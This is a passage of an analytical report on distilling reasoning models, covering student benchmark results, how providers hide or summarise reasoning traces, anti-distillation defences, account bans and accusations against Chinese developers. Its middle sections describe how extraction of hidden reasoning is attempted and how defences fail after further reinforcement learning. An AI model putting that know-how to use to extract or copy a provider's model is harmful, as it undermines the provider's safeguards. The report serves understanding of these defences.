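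The student's AIME score rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, its MATH score from 84.0% to 92.6%, and its GPQA score from 49.0% to 56.6%. Adding the word "Wait" whenever the model tried to stop reasoning raised its AIME score further, to 56.7%, compared with the teacher's 60.0%. The student also beat o1-preview, OpenAI's early version of o1, which scored 44.6% on AIME. But o1-preview did much better on GPQA, scoring 73.3%.

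Choosing the examples well mattered more than having many. Training on a random 1,000 from the same collection gave 36.7% on AIME 2024. Training on all 59,000 gave 53.3%, which is one more of the 30 problems than the model trained on the selected 1,000 solved. The selected traces were useful even though an automatic grader judged only 53.6% of them correct.

This doesn't hold for small student models. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) compares DeepSeek's student models with Qwen2.5 models of several sizes that were fine-tuned on the same 1,000 examples.

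| Student's parameters | AIME, 1,000 traces | AIME, 800,000 traces | GPQA, 1,000 traces | GPQA, 800,000 traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 6.7 | 40.0 | 17.7 | 40.4 |
| 14 billion | 23.3 | 58.6 | 41.4 | 55.8 |
| 32 billion | 36.7 | 83.3 | 60.1 | 59.6 |

A 32-billion-parameter model trained on 1,000 traces did as well on GPQA as one trained on 800,000, but much worse on AIME. At 1.5 billion parameters, the model trained on 1,000 traces did much worse on both. The number of traces was not the only difference between the models, because they also had different teachers and DeepSeek started its smallest student from a version of Qwen2.5 specialised in mathematics.

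A 32-billion-parameter model trained on Bespoke-Stratos, a dataset of 17,000 reasoning traces from R1, scored 63.3% on AIME. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the same data scored 14.3%, about the same as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was not trained on the traces. A larger model seems to need only a demonstration of how to use its abilities, while a smaller one also has to learn some of the steps.

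Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, tested how capable a 7-billion-parameter student becomes when trained on much more data. They ran over 1,000 experiments, changing one part of the recipe at a time and fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31,600 examples in each. They then used the best choices to build a set of 1.2 million examples, with QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, as the teacher.

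| | Before | After 1.2 million traces |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, % | 15.0 | 69.0 |
| AIME 2025, % | 8.0 | 53.3 |
| MATH, % | 70.8 | 90.0 |
| GPQA Diamond, % | 24.6 | 53.7 |
| LiveCodeBench, later problems, % | 16.3 | 51.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, multiple choice, % | 12.7 | 10.2 |

The choice of questions mattered a great deal. Guha and colleagues had R1 answer questions from 27 sources of programming problems, and the resulting students' average scores ranged from 21.6% to 38.8%, depending on the source. Two good sources worked better than a mixture of 16. None of the methods they tried for discarding bad answers made a significant difference. Along with the many wrong traces in s1, this suggests that a student learns more from how a trace proceeds than from whether it reaches the right answer. A follower may therefore not need to check answers as DeepSeek did, at least for fine-tuning.

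Small score differences between studies don't mean much, because the same student model can score very differently depending on who tests it. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student scored 49.1% on GPQA according to DeepSeek, 51.5% in *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* and 33.2% in *OpenThoughts*. *OpenThoughts* reports that its own model beat DeepSeek's by 20.5 points, but the lead is under 5 points if DeepSeek's figure is right.

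### Is it the reasoning or just the answers?

A student might improve just from seeing many questions with correct answers. To test this, researchers can train a second student on the same questions and answers without the reasoning. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison using reasoning text from three commercial models. The student was Llama-3.2-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model from Meta. The scores, in per cent, are averages over three training runs.

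| Training data | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Questions and answers only | 3.4 | 11.3 |
| Traces from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.8 | 12.1 |
| Traces from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.6 | 16.3 |
| Traces from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.8 | 14.8 |

On GSM8K, nearly all of the gain came from the reasoning. On the harder MATH problems, training on the reasoning traces raised scores only 1 to 5 points above training on the answers alone. The near-zero scores without training probably reflect the answer format more than the model's arithmetic, so the student trained only on answers is the fairer baseline.

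The three commercial models were no better as teachers than a much weaker one. In the main experiments of Allouah and colleagues, the same student reached about 57% on GSM8K and 15% on MATH after learning from DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter distilled model, which itself solves only 62% of the MATH problems. The student or its training, rather than the quality of the teacher, therefore probably limited the scores.

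It is hard to tell which of the two it was. The researchers used about 5,000 questions per benchmark in the experiments with the 7-billion-parameter teacher, and they capped the traces at 1,024 tokens, a fifth of the average length of DeepSeek's examples. DeepSeek's smallest student has half as many parameters as Llama-3.2-3B and scored 84% on MATH problems after training on 800,000 longer traces. Small models can therefore score well above 16%, but 16% is a realistic result for a small general-purpose model trained on a few thousand short traces.

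Written reasoning may matter less for learning to use tools than for learning mathematics. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) describes a student trained to imitate a stronger model's recorded attempts at website tasks, including its reasoning and its actions, such as clicks and typed text. The student completed 41.5% of the tasks in WebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites, and 33.6% when trained on the actions alone. The actions already divide a task into steps, unlike a bare answer to a mathematics problem.

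Cutting the reasoning short was worse than removing it. The student completed 31.0% of the tasks when the researchers kept the first 500 characters of each passage of reasoning, and 26.8% when they kept the first 250. The researchers suggest that the student learned to break off mid-thought.

### When a stronger teacher makes a worse student

Guha and colleagues found that QwQ-32B was a better teacher than R1, even though R1 scores higher on most of the benchmarks they used, by 8 points on GPQA and 23 on JEEBench, a set of problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. With QwQ's traces for the mathematics questions, the student averaged 44.2% over all the benchmarks, compared with 41.6% with R1's. The difference was largest on mathematics, 71.6% to 64.8%. With traces from the third teacher they tried, Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus, the student averaged only 30.6%.

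One possible explanation is that QwQ and the student both come from Alibaba's Qwen family, so QwQ's way of writing is easier for the student to learn. *From Weeks to Hours* (2026) uses a similar idea to choose a teacher without fine-tuning a student for each candidate. Each candidate restates a sample of problems in its own words, and the candidates are ranked by how well the student predicts the restatements. If the candidates start solving the problems instead, how well the student predicts their first words doesn't correlate with how much it learns. The paper also warns against choosing individual reasoning steps this way, because the steps the student predicts poorly are often the ones it can learn most from.

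*TraceForge* (Wang, 2026) tested the effect of style with newer models. The student was the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 base model, and each version trained on 5,000 examples from programming sessions. One version learned from the reasoning and answers of Fable 5, an Anthropic model. Another learned from the same answers, but with new reasoning that a Qwen model wrote in Qwen's usual style. A third learned from the reasoning and answers of Qwen3.8-Max, the strongest Qwen model. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on two sets of short programming tasks.

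| Source of the training data | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5's reasoning and answers | 64.6 | 52.4 |
| Fable 5's answers, reasoning in the style of Qwen | 68.3 | 59.5 |
| Qwen3.8-Max's reasoning and answers | 47.0 | 24.6 |

Wang concludes that students learn more easily from reasoning in a familiar style. That is hard to accept as the whole explanation, because Qwen3.8-Max's reasoning was also in the family style and its student did worst by far. Wang noticed that this student often fell into loops, repeating itself with small variations, and suspects the cause was distilling from a model that was itself distilled, but didn't test this.

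The evidence for the style effect is also weak. Wang trained each version only once, and the lead on HumanEval+ is six problems out of 164. Midway through training, the score of the student learning from Fable 5's own reasoning fell to 34% and then recovered, a much larger swing than the final difference. Wang offers the method as a data service, and so has an interest in the result.

Stronger teachers sometimes make better students. Muennighoff and colleagues later replaced their Gemini traces with traces from R1, which scores about 20 points higher than that Gemini model on AIME. In tests reported in *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners*, this raised the 32-billion-parameter student from 36.7% to 43.3% on AIME, a gain of only two problems, and from 60.1% to 62.1% on GPQA.

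A follower training a small student may therefore do as well with a weaker open-weight teacher, whose traces it can generate freely, as with the strongest model available. None of these experiments used a student close to the frontier, where a teacher's extra ability probably matters more.

### Narrow gains

The students' gains are largest on the kind of problem they trained on. Most of the training sets consist of competition mathematics and programming, and so do most of the tests. Students can learn to solve new problems of a familiar type, rather than merely memorising answers. Guha and colleagues kept several benchmarks out of their experiments until the end, and their student improved from 8% to 53% on AIME 2025 and from 2% to 43% on problems from HMMT, another mathematics competition.

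Training on over a million reasoning traces did not improve Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions that need specialised knowledge from many academic fields. On the multiple-choice part, the model scored 12.7% before the training and 10.2% afterwards. None of the eight small reasoning models that Guha and colleagues compared scored above 12.7%, whether their developers had used distillation, RL or both. Scores this low may be close to guessing, so the small drop isn't good evidence that the model forgot anything.

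The clearest case of lost recall is still the 2023 experiment, in which the 7-billion-parameter model's score on Natural Questions fell from 17% to 10%. Recent studies more often find that knowledge stays about the same. In Wang's experiment, students of different teachers scored within 1.6 points of each other on each of three general-knowledge and reading tests. These tests didn't involve a reasoning trace, and Wang gives no scores for the untrained model, so it's unclear whether the training caused a loss. Epoch AI observes that OpenAI's "mini" models, which it assumes are distilled from larger ones, often do worse than the originals on tasks that require a lot of recall.

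Longer reasoning is not a good substitute for knowledge either. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) tested 14 reasoning models, including DeepSeek's students, with different amounts of reasoning. The researchers extended the students' reasoning by adding "Wait" up to 12 times. More reasoning didn't reliably help on questions that depend on facts, because a model can work out a missed algebra step by rechecking its work but can't recover a date it never learned.

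Students trained on mathematics and programming contests do especially badly on tasks that require them to act. In the *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) comparison of open models on agent benchmarks, DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student averaged 0.5%, and the student that Guha and colleagues trained on 1.2 million traces averaged 0.6%. Their small size explains part of this, since a 7-billion-parameter model trained for software engineering averaged only 3.0%. The 32-billion-parameter models trained on software tasks averaged 20% to 35%.

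## What can a follower learn when the leader hides its reasoning or limits access?

Many of the best student models of 2025 learned from R1 and QwQ-32B, which anyone can download and whose reasoning is fully visible. The strongest closed models offer less. Their providers decide whether a customer gets the full reasoning trace, a summary of it or only the answer. Providers can also monitor for copying, refuse customers or keep a model for internal use.

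### What providers show

OpenAI has hidden its models' raw reasoning since o1. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, but the Claude 4 models return a summary, according to *Differences in thinking across model versions*, a guide from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, which resells Claude. The change was small at first, since only about 5% of thought processes were long enough to need condensing, according to Anthropic. Anthropic's current documentation says that customers never see the raw reasoning and that a setting can omit the summary too. That setting is the default on some models, including Opus 4.7.

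Google made a similar change. It still showed Gemini's reasoning when Muennighoff and colleagues collected their traces, but Allouah and colleagues list Google with OpenAI and Anthropic among the providers that now hide or summarise their models' reasoning. DeepSeek and Alibaba can't hide the reasoning of their open-weight models, since anyone can run those models on their own chips.

The companies give both commercial and safety reasons for hiding reasoning and limiting access. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* explained that hidden reasoning can contain information the model left out of its answer and can help others reproduce the model's abilities. Two months later, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* put safety first, especially cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) similarly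 argues that companies have released models copied from frontier models without matching safeguards. Both companies could also lose customers to cheaper copies, so it is hard to tell how much safety concerns influenced their decisions.

### What a summary is worth

The reasoning text that Allouah and colleagues collected from GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview consisted of the summaries that customers see, though their paper sometimes calls them traces. They therefore also compared summaries with full traces. On GSM8K, the student's gain over learning from answers alone was roughly 90% to 95% as large with the summaries as with full traces from DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model. On MATH there was no clear difference. But the full traces came from a much weaker teacher, so the comparison doesn't show how much the student would have gained from the commercial models'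 full traces. GSM8K problems also take only a few steps, so a short summary can include nearly all of them, whereas a summary of a 10,000-token trace has to leave most of it out.

*OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that OpenAI trained students on harder tasks, in coding and defensive security, using either exact traces or summaries. The students trained on exact traces did better, even after a small amount of RL. OpenAI published this as a reason for protecting its traces, so it has an interest in the result.

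In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) gave students further RL after distillation and found that data that is easy to get from current commercial interfaces improved the students' reasoning as much as full hidden traces did. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, likewise found that hiding a model's traces does not remove their teaching value.

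These results may differ because of the amount of RL and the kind of task. RL needs a student that solves a problem at least occasionally, and training on imperfect demonstrations can be enough to get it there. In mathematics, where a program can check answers with little compute, the student can then improve a lot without further demonstrations. Long coding or security tasks take much more compute per attempt. If this explanation is right, a follower can still learn from a leader that hides its reasoning, but it has to do more RL, which is hard for a developer with a tenth of the leader's chips.

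A leader can't hide the actions of a model working as an agent, because the customer's own software has to carry out its clicks and commands. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* found that a student trained only on the teacher's actions completed about four-fifths as many website tasks as one trained on its reasoning too. When the researchers gave the teacher, Gemini 3 Pro, a larger thinking budget, the reasoning it showed got no longer. They suspect that it did more of its thinking out of sight and wrote out a condensed version.

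### Reasoning that leaves out steps

A trace can also be too terse to teach much. One model might write only "17 × 24 = 408", while another would write out 17 × 20 and 17 × 4 and add them. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (Luo, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters by giving one model's reasoning on competition mathematics problems to a second model, without the final answer. The second model then had to answer without any reasoning of its own.

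Every recipient could use reasoning from GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 with little loss of accuracy. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was the most compressed. Strong recipients nearly matched Astra's accuracy when they used it, but weaker ones fell short, and Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Nano fell furthest. Weaker models sometimes gave a wrong answer even when the trace contained the right one, though they still did much better with Astra's reasoning than without it. Unaided ability doesn't fully explain the differences, since GPT-5.4 Nano and DeepSeek-V4-Flash score about the same unaided but benefited to different degrees.

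Luo and colleagues didn't train any models on the traces, so it is only a guess that students would show the same pattern. If they do, terse reasoning mostly hinders developers who want a small, cheap copy, because a follower whose own model is already close to the frontier could fill in the missing steps. Shorter reasoning also costs less to generate, which gives leaders a reason to shorten it even if they aren't trying to prevent copying. Traces may therefore become less useful to small students.

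### Making outputs poorer training data

Instead of hiding the reasoning, a provider can change it so that a student learns less from it. In a method called antidistillation sampling (ADS), the provider uses a small model as a stand-in for the follower's student. At each token, it estimates which choices would improve that small model most if it trained on them, and makes those choices less probable. These estimates take a lot of compute. Allouah and colleagues propose a cheaper rule, which they call Product-of-Experts (PoE):

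p(token) ∝ p_T(token)^(1 − γ) × p_S(token)^γ

Here p_T is the probability from the provider's model, p_S is the probability from the small model, and γ sets the strength of the defence. Suppose the provider's model gives the first of two candidate tokens a probability of 90%, and the small model gives each 50%. With γ = 0.65, the first token's probability falls to about 68%. The rule weakens the choices that reflect something the provider's model has learned and the small model hasn't, and a student has the most to learn from those choices.

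Allouah and colleagues tested both methods on two kinds of student model. One gave equal weight to all the training text, and the other gave more weight to the examples that helped it most. The table has their GSM8K results.

| | Accuracy of the provider's model, % | Ordinary student, % | Selective student, % | Generation time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 87.2 | 57 | 57 | 1× |
| ADS | 82.1 | 34 | 52 | 2.9× |
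| PoE | 81.6 | 39 | 49 | 1.6× |

ADS looks strong against the ordinary student. But it lowers the selective student's accuracy by only about 5 points, while lowering the provider's own accuracy by 5 points and nearly tripling generation time. PoE lowers the selective student's accuracy by about 7 points, with a similar loss of accuracy for the provider and much less generation time. The overhead would probably be smaller for a large commercial model, since the small model here had 3 billion parameters and the model it protected had only 7 billion.

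The defences also need careful tuning. When the researchers swapped in a stand-in model with 1.5 billion parameters and left ADS at the same strength, the accuracy of the provider's model dropped to 21%, and they had to retune the defence to restore it. Customers may also find the traces harder to check. A language-model judge scored how easily a person could check each trace, and ADS produced fewer high-scoring traces than PoE.

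Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, change the reasoning after the model has written it. They report that this cut a student's GSM8K score from 57.7% to 8.6%, while the provider's model improved slightly, from 88.8% to 91.6%. This seems a much better trade-off than ADS or PoE, but in practice the defence mostly works by removing the reasoning. When Allouah and colleagues examined the rewritten training data that Ma and Yeoh's team had released, the median trace had shrunk from 240 words to two.

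*DistillGuard* (2026) tested nine defences against distillation on Qwen3-14B. Only removing the reasoning had a substantial effect on student models, and it also cut the teacher's score on a set of MATH problems from 78.4% to 12.6%. The defences that did little harm to users gave little protection. Commercial providers can avoid the loss of accuracy by letting the model reason at full length but hiding the text. Customers then get the answer but can't check how the model reached it.

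Published results for these defences depend heavily on what researchers assume about the copier. In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) show that whether ADS counts as effective depends on how many requests the copier can make, how much data it has and how it uses the interface. Javaheri and colleagues add that most researchers test a student straight after distillation, and that some defences that look good at that point fail once the student has had further RL. They suggest that defences covering whole batches of outputs may work better than ones that alter each response separately.

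### Detecting and blocking copying

A provider can spot signs of distillation across many requests even when each one looks ordinary. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how a request for careful data analysis becomes suspicious when variations on it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. Anthropic runs classifiers to detect these patterns and shares the signs it finds with other AI companies and cloud providers. It has also tightened checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because fraudulent accounts most often used those routes.

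Blocking an account doesn't necessarily stop the person behind it. Anthropic says it once found a single network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time, with new accounts replacing the ones Anthropic banned. OpenAI bans thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week for distillation, according to an automated news summary, DoNews' *OpenAI发布对抗性蒸馏防御措施，推理链提取成功率大幅下降* (2026). So bans probably make copying more expensive and less reliable without ending it.

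OpenAI and Anthropic report large gains from newer safeguards against models revealing their hidden reasoning. In OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier requests succeeded 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra, according to O'Shei. DoNews reports that the rate for reasoning from the current request fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, in tests with six attacking models. Anthropic, which measured real use, estimates that its new methods cut the reasoning tokens copiers collect by 90% to 99%, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters report. That estimate doesn't cover answers and actions.

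Each company measured its own defences. Anthropic calls its evidence early, and it can count only the copying it recognises. Still, a cut of this size should matter. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that a student model's abilities depend partly on how many outputs its developer can obtain and partly on the compute available to train it.

A follower that would otherwise have collected 800,000 traces, as many examples as DeepSeek used for its students, would have 8,000 to 80,000 after a cut of 90% to 99%. The model trained on the 17,000 Bespoke-Stratos traces scored 10 to 20 points below DeepSeek's student of the same size on AIME, so a follower might lose no more than that on competition mathematics even after a 98% cut. The loss could be greater on long tasks with tools, which probably need more varied examples.

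These restrictions also affect ordinary customers. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) reports that Anthropic's classifiers wrongly flag fewer than 0.1% of requests, but that a customer can be charged for a blocked request even if the model doesn't answer. If the rate applied evenly, a company that sent a million legitimate requests could have up to 1,000 of them blocked. O'Shei, a software developer, objects more strongly to the loss of visible reasoning, which customers still pay for. Reasoning often contains the first sign that an automated process is going wrong, and without it an agent may run longer before anyone stops it. In testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) described the general problem as a trade-off between preventing misuse and making products easy to get.

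### Keeping the best model back

A follower can't train on outputs it can't get, so the strongest defence is to sell the best model to a few chosen customers or to nobody. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude commercially in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research also have to apply for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. Fable 5.2, which is on general sale, is the same underlying model with strong safeguards in those two fields. This arrangement makes the most dangerous skills harder to copy, but a follower that gets past the other defences can still learn most of what the model does.

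Keeping a model entirely private has a larger effect on the lag. Suppose the leader holds its best model back for six months. If the leader's effective compute grows 50-fold a year, as Epoch AI's central estimates imply, it grows about sevenfold in that time (50^0.5 ≈ 7.1). The best public model a follower could learn from would then be about sevenfold behind the leader's internal models in effective compute. With tenfold annual growth, the gap would be about threefold.

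Comparisons between public models would barely show this, because they measure the follower's lag from the leader's release, and copying can start almost immediately after that. Anthropic alleges that one developer redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. A follower that relied entirely on copying would fall a further six months behind the leader's private model. One that does its own pretraining and RL would lose less ground, because it would still make progress while it waited.

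A withheld model earns nothing from customers, though it can still help with the leader's own research. By Epoch AI's estimates for 2025, if Anthropic had stopped selling and moved all the compute that served customers into research, its research compute would have grown by about two-thirds. By the formula for the lag, with 50-fold growth, that would have added about a month and a half to its lead. But Anthropic would have given up the sales that help pay for all its compute, a poor trade for any company that depends on customers or has to persuade investors that customers will come.

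Competition makes withholding a model even harder. If Anthropic holds a model back and OpenAI sells one that is nearly as good, customers can move to OpenAI and followers can learn from OpenAI's model instead. Withholding protects a lead only if the leader is well ahead of everyone else who sells access, or if the other leading companies withhold their models too. A leader could compromise by selling a smaller model and keeping the larger one private. That would protect the larger model's broad knowledge, but a follower training small students might lose little, since weaker teachers often trained such students as well as stronger ones did.

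Withholding a model also doesn't prevent the other ways of catching up. The think tank CNAS (2026) lists adversarial distillation alongside industrial espionage and getting more computing power by smuggling chips, renting foreign hardware or making chips at home. Spies can still target a private model, and it is more valuable to them the further it is ahead of the models on sale.

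## Which developers are accused of training on rivals' outputs, and what has been shown?

Nearly all the public evidence of copying comes from companies that believe a rival copied them. A provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic can see which accounts sent it requests, how many they sent and what they asked for, and it can often work out who was behind them, but it can't see what customers do with the answers. It has to infer whether a customer trained a model on them and whether that model improved as a result, and the strength of the evidence for those inferences varies considerably between accusations.

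### OpenAI and DeepSeek

In late January 2025, days after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had seen some evidence of distillation and suspected DeepSeek. It did not publish the evidence. Later that year, the US House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party found it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation to create R1 from OpenAI's models, according to Mahmood (2026), who testified to the committee for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. The committee probably depended on OpenAI for this finding, because OpenAI holds the records of requests to its models.

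OpenAI gave more detail in a February 2026 memo to the same committee. It said DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs, according to Just Security, an online law and policy journal. DeepSeek and the Chinese embassy in Washington did not immediately respond to requests for comment, and OpenAI declined to discuss the memo, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge*.

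Even if OpenAI is right about the accounts, it is unclear how much its models contributed to R1. The obvious model to copy was o1, but OpenAI hid its raw reasoning, and DeepSeek could get reasoning examples from its own model, R1-Zero. Other developers, such as the DAPO team, also got large gains from RL without traces from o1. DeepSeek therefore didn't need o1's outputs to get most of R1's reasoning ability, though they may have helped.

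Google made a similar complaint that month. It said a single campaign had sent Gemini more than 100,000 requests in an attempt to clone it, and blamed companies and researchers seeking a competitive edge, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*.

### Anthropic's counts

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had together generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and it published figures for each company. That averages about 700 exchanges per account, which many busy legitimate customers would also reach.

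Anthropic linked the accounts to the companies through network addresses, request metadata and shared infrastructure, and in some cases other companies had seen the same behaviour on their own platforms. Anthropic says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and that metadata from Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Outsiders can't check these matches because Anthropic did not release the records.

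The topics of the requests are some evidence of their purpose. Moonshot's covered coding, data analysis, computer vision, and the use of tools and computers, while MiniMax's concentrated on coding and tool use. DeepSeek's included general reasoning, grading answers against rubrics, and finding safe alternatives to politically sensitive questions, such as ones about dissidents or party leaders. A Chinese AI developer would have little apparent use for those alternatives except as training data.

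The MiniMax case comes closest to linking the requests to a particular model. Anthropic noticed the campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, and found that the campaign's timing matched MiniMax's public product plans. MiniMax therefore probably wanted the outputs for that model. Nobody outside MiniMax knows how many of the outputs it used or how well the model would have performed without them.

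Anthropic later accused Alibaba of generating 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between April and June 2026, about 1.7 times as many as the other three companies combined. Anthropic called this the largest distillation campaign against Claude, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

### How much training data is that?

An exchange can be a one-line question or a long programming task, so we need to convert the counts into tokens to compare them with training sets. The table gives the totals in billions of tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. That range is plausible for coding with tools, where each request includes the files and earlier steps the model needs.

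| | Exchanges alleged | At 10,000 tokens each | At 25,000 tokens each |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5 | 3.75 |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34 | 85 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130 | 325 |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 288 | 720 |

On these assumptions, Moonshot and MiniMax together collected about 160 to 410 billion tokens, which is 8 to 20 times the roughly 20 billion that Ai2 used to fine-tune Olmo 3.

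DeepSeek's share is small by comparison, at less than 1% of the exchanges in Anthropic's February report. It is still enough to matter as training data, because DeepSeek trained all its distilled models on only about 4.3 billion tokens. That many exchanges could teach a model a particular skill, but could hardly explain the general strength of DeepSeek's models. Their effect depends on whether DeepSeek used them for fine-tuning, grading or just an experiment.

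The larger totals probably overstate the amount of useful text, because a model working with tools receives the whole conversation again at every step. In a programming session of 20 requests, for example, the first might contain 6,000 tokens, and each later one might repeat everything before it and add 1,000 more. The session would average 15,500 tokens per exchange, which is within the assumed range, and total 310,000. Without the repetition, it would contain only 25,000 tokens, about a twelfth as many. If all of Moonshot's and MiniMax's 16.4 million exchanges came from sessions like this, they would contain about 20 billion tokens without the repetition, or roughly one Olmo 3 fine-tuning set. Claude would have written only some of that, since the rest would be instructions, files and the results of running commands.

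Collecting this text also takes few chips. Anthropic argues that extraction at scale requires access to advanced chips, and therefore that distillation strengthens the case for restricting chip exports to China. The arithmetic gives this little support if the companies used the outputs only for fine-tuning. Training a model with 37 billion active parameters, like R1, on 410 billion tokens would take about

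6 × 37 billion × 410 billion ≈ 9 × 10^22 operations,

or about 3% of what DeepSeek-V3's pretraining took. The argument is stronger if the companies used Claude to write tasks for RL, which Anthropic says was sometimes the aim, because RL on those tasks would take much more compute.

Anthropic has consistently supported export controls, and says that outsiders unaware of distillation wrongly take Chinese progress as proof that the controls have failed. It therefore has a political as well as a commercial reason to emphasise the effect of copying. It has less reason to invent accounts or exchanges, so what it reports observing is more credible than its claim that Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on American models.

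### The US government's case

On 23 April, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agency heads a memo known as NSTM-4. In it, he accused mostly China-based actors of running industrial-scale campaigns to extract capabilities from American models, and said the government would share intelligence with American companies and help them develop defences, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*.

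Kratsios also conceded that the copies don't have the full capabilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*. TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’* reports that a State Department cable soon afterwards named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Anthropic had named the same three companies in February, so the cable may have added no new evidence.

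The most detailed official document is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, a cybersecurity advisory (AA26-251A) that the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published on 8 September 2026. The agencies accuse six companies and call distillation the core of those companies' AI development, "not merely a supplement".

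| | Models allegedly copied | Alleged purpose |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 12, including versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok | Training R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot | 18, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-4o | Training Kimi K2 and K3 |
| Alibaba | Claude models and GPT-5 | Software engineering, customer service and other skills |
| MiniMax | Claude and Gemini models | Reasoning and software engineering in its M2 model |
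| StepFun | Claude and GPT-5 models | Coding and agent skills in its Step 4 model |
| Z.AI (Zhipu AI) | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | Reasoning |

The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is core to the accused companies' model development. The scale shows how much text a company collected, but not how much that text improved its models. Measuring the improvement would require training the same model with and without the copied text, which only the accused companies could do.

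Some of the agencies' claims are also hard to reconcile with the models' release dates. The agencies say that DeepSeek copied the 12 models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released the original R1 in January 2025, and at least eight of the 12 came out after that, including Claude 3.7 in February and Grok 4 in July. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in August and September, after the period the agencies give. DeepSeek updated both R1 and V3 during 2025, so the agencies may have meant the later versions. In that case, most of their list is irrelevant to how DeepSeek built the original R1. The list also omits o1, the model R1 is usually suspected of copying.

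Moonshot's list has similar problems. It includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published for anyone to download, and it counts Google's image model twice, once as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and once under its nickname, Nano Banana. These problems suggest that the agencies assembled the lists from material of uneven quality, perhaps by including every model that appeared in some set of records, but they don't show that the campaigns never happened.

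The agencies describe billions of tokens over millions of exchanges, which implies something like a thousand tokens per exchange, though the wording is too vague to rely on heavily. If that figure is about right, Moonshot's and MiniMax's combined 16.4 million exchanges would contain about 16 billion tokens, close to the lower estimate from the programming session example.

The agencies say MiniMax's engineers also used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to write and check the company's own software. This would break Anthropic's ban on Chinese customers, but it isn't distillation. If Anthropic's count of 13 million exchanges includes any of this work, MiniMax collected fewer than 13 million as training data.

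The agencies are most cautious about the Chinese state's role, writing that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". They present no direct evidence that the state directed or coordinated the campaigns, as SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out. SecureWorld also notes that the advisory accompanies a wider policy push that includes NSTM-4, so the agencies were supporting a policy as well as warning security staff.

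The agencies also call the reported $5.6 million cost of training DeepSeek-V3 misleading because it excludes the cost of data obtained by distillation. DeepSeek had said from the start that the figure covered only the final training run. Buying the data would have added little. The high estimate of the output DeepSeek obtained from Claude is 3.75 billion tokens, which would cost $225,000 at the $60 per million tokens that OpenAI charged for o1, or about 4% of $5.6 million. But DeepSeek may have avoided the far larger cost of building the model that generated the data.

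### Moonshot and Kimi K3

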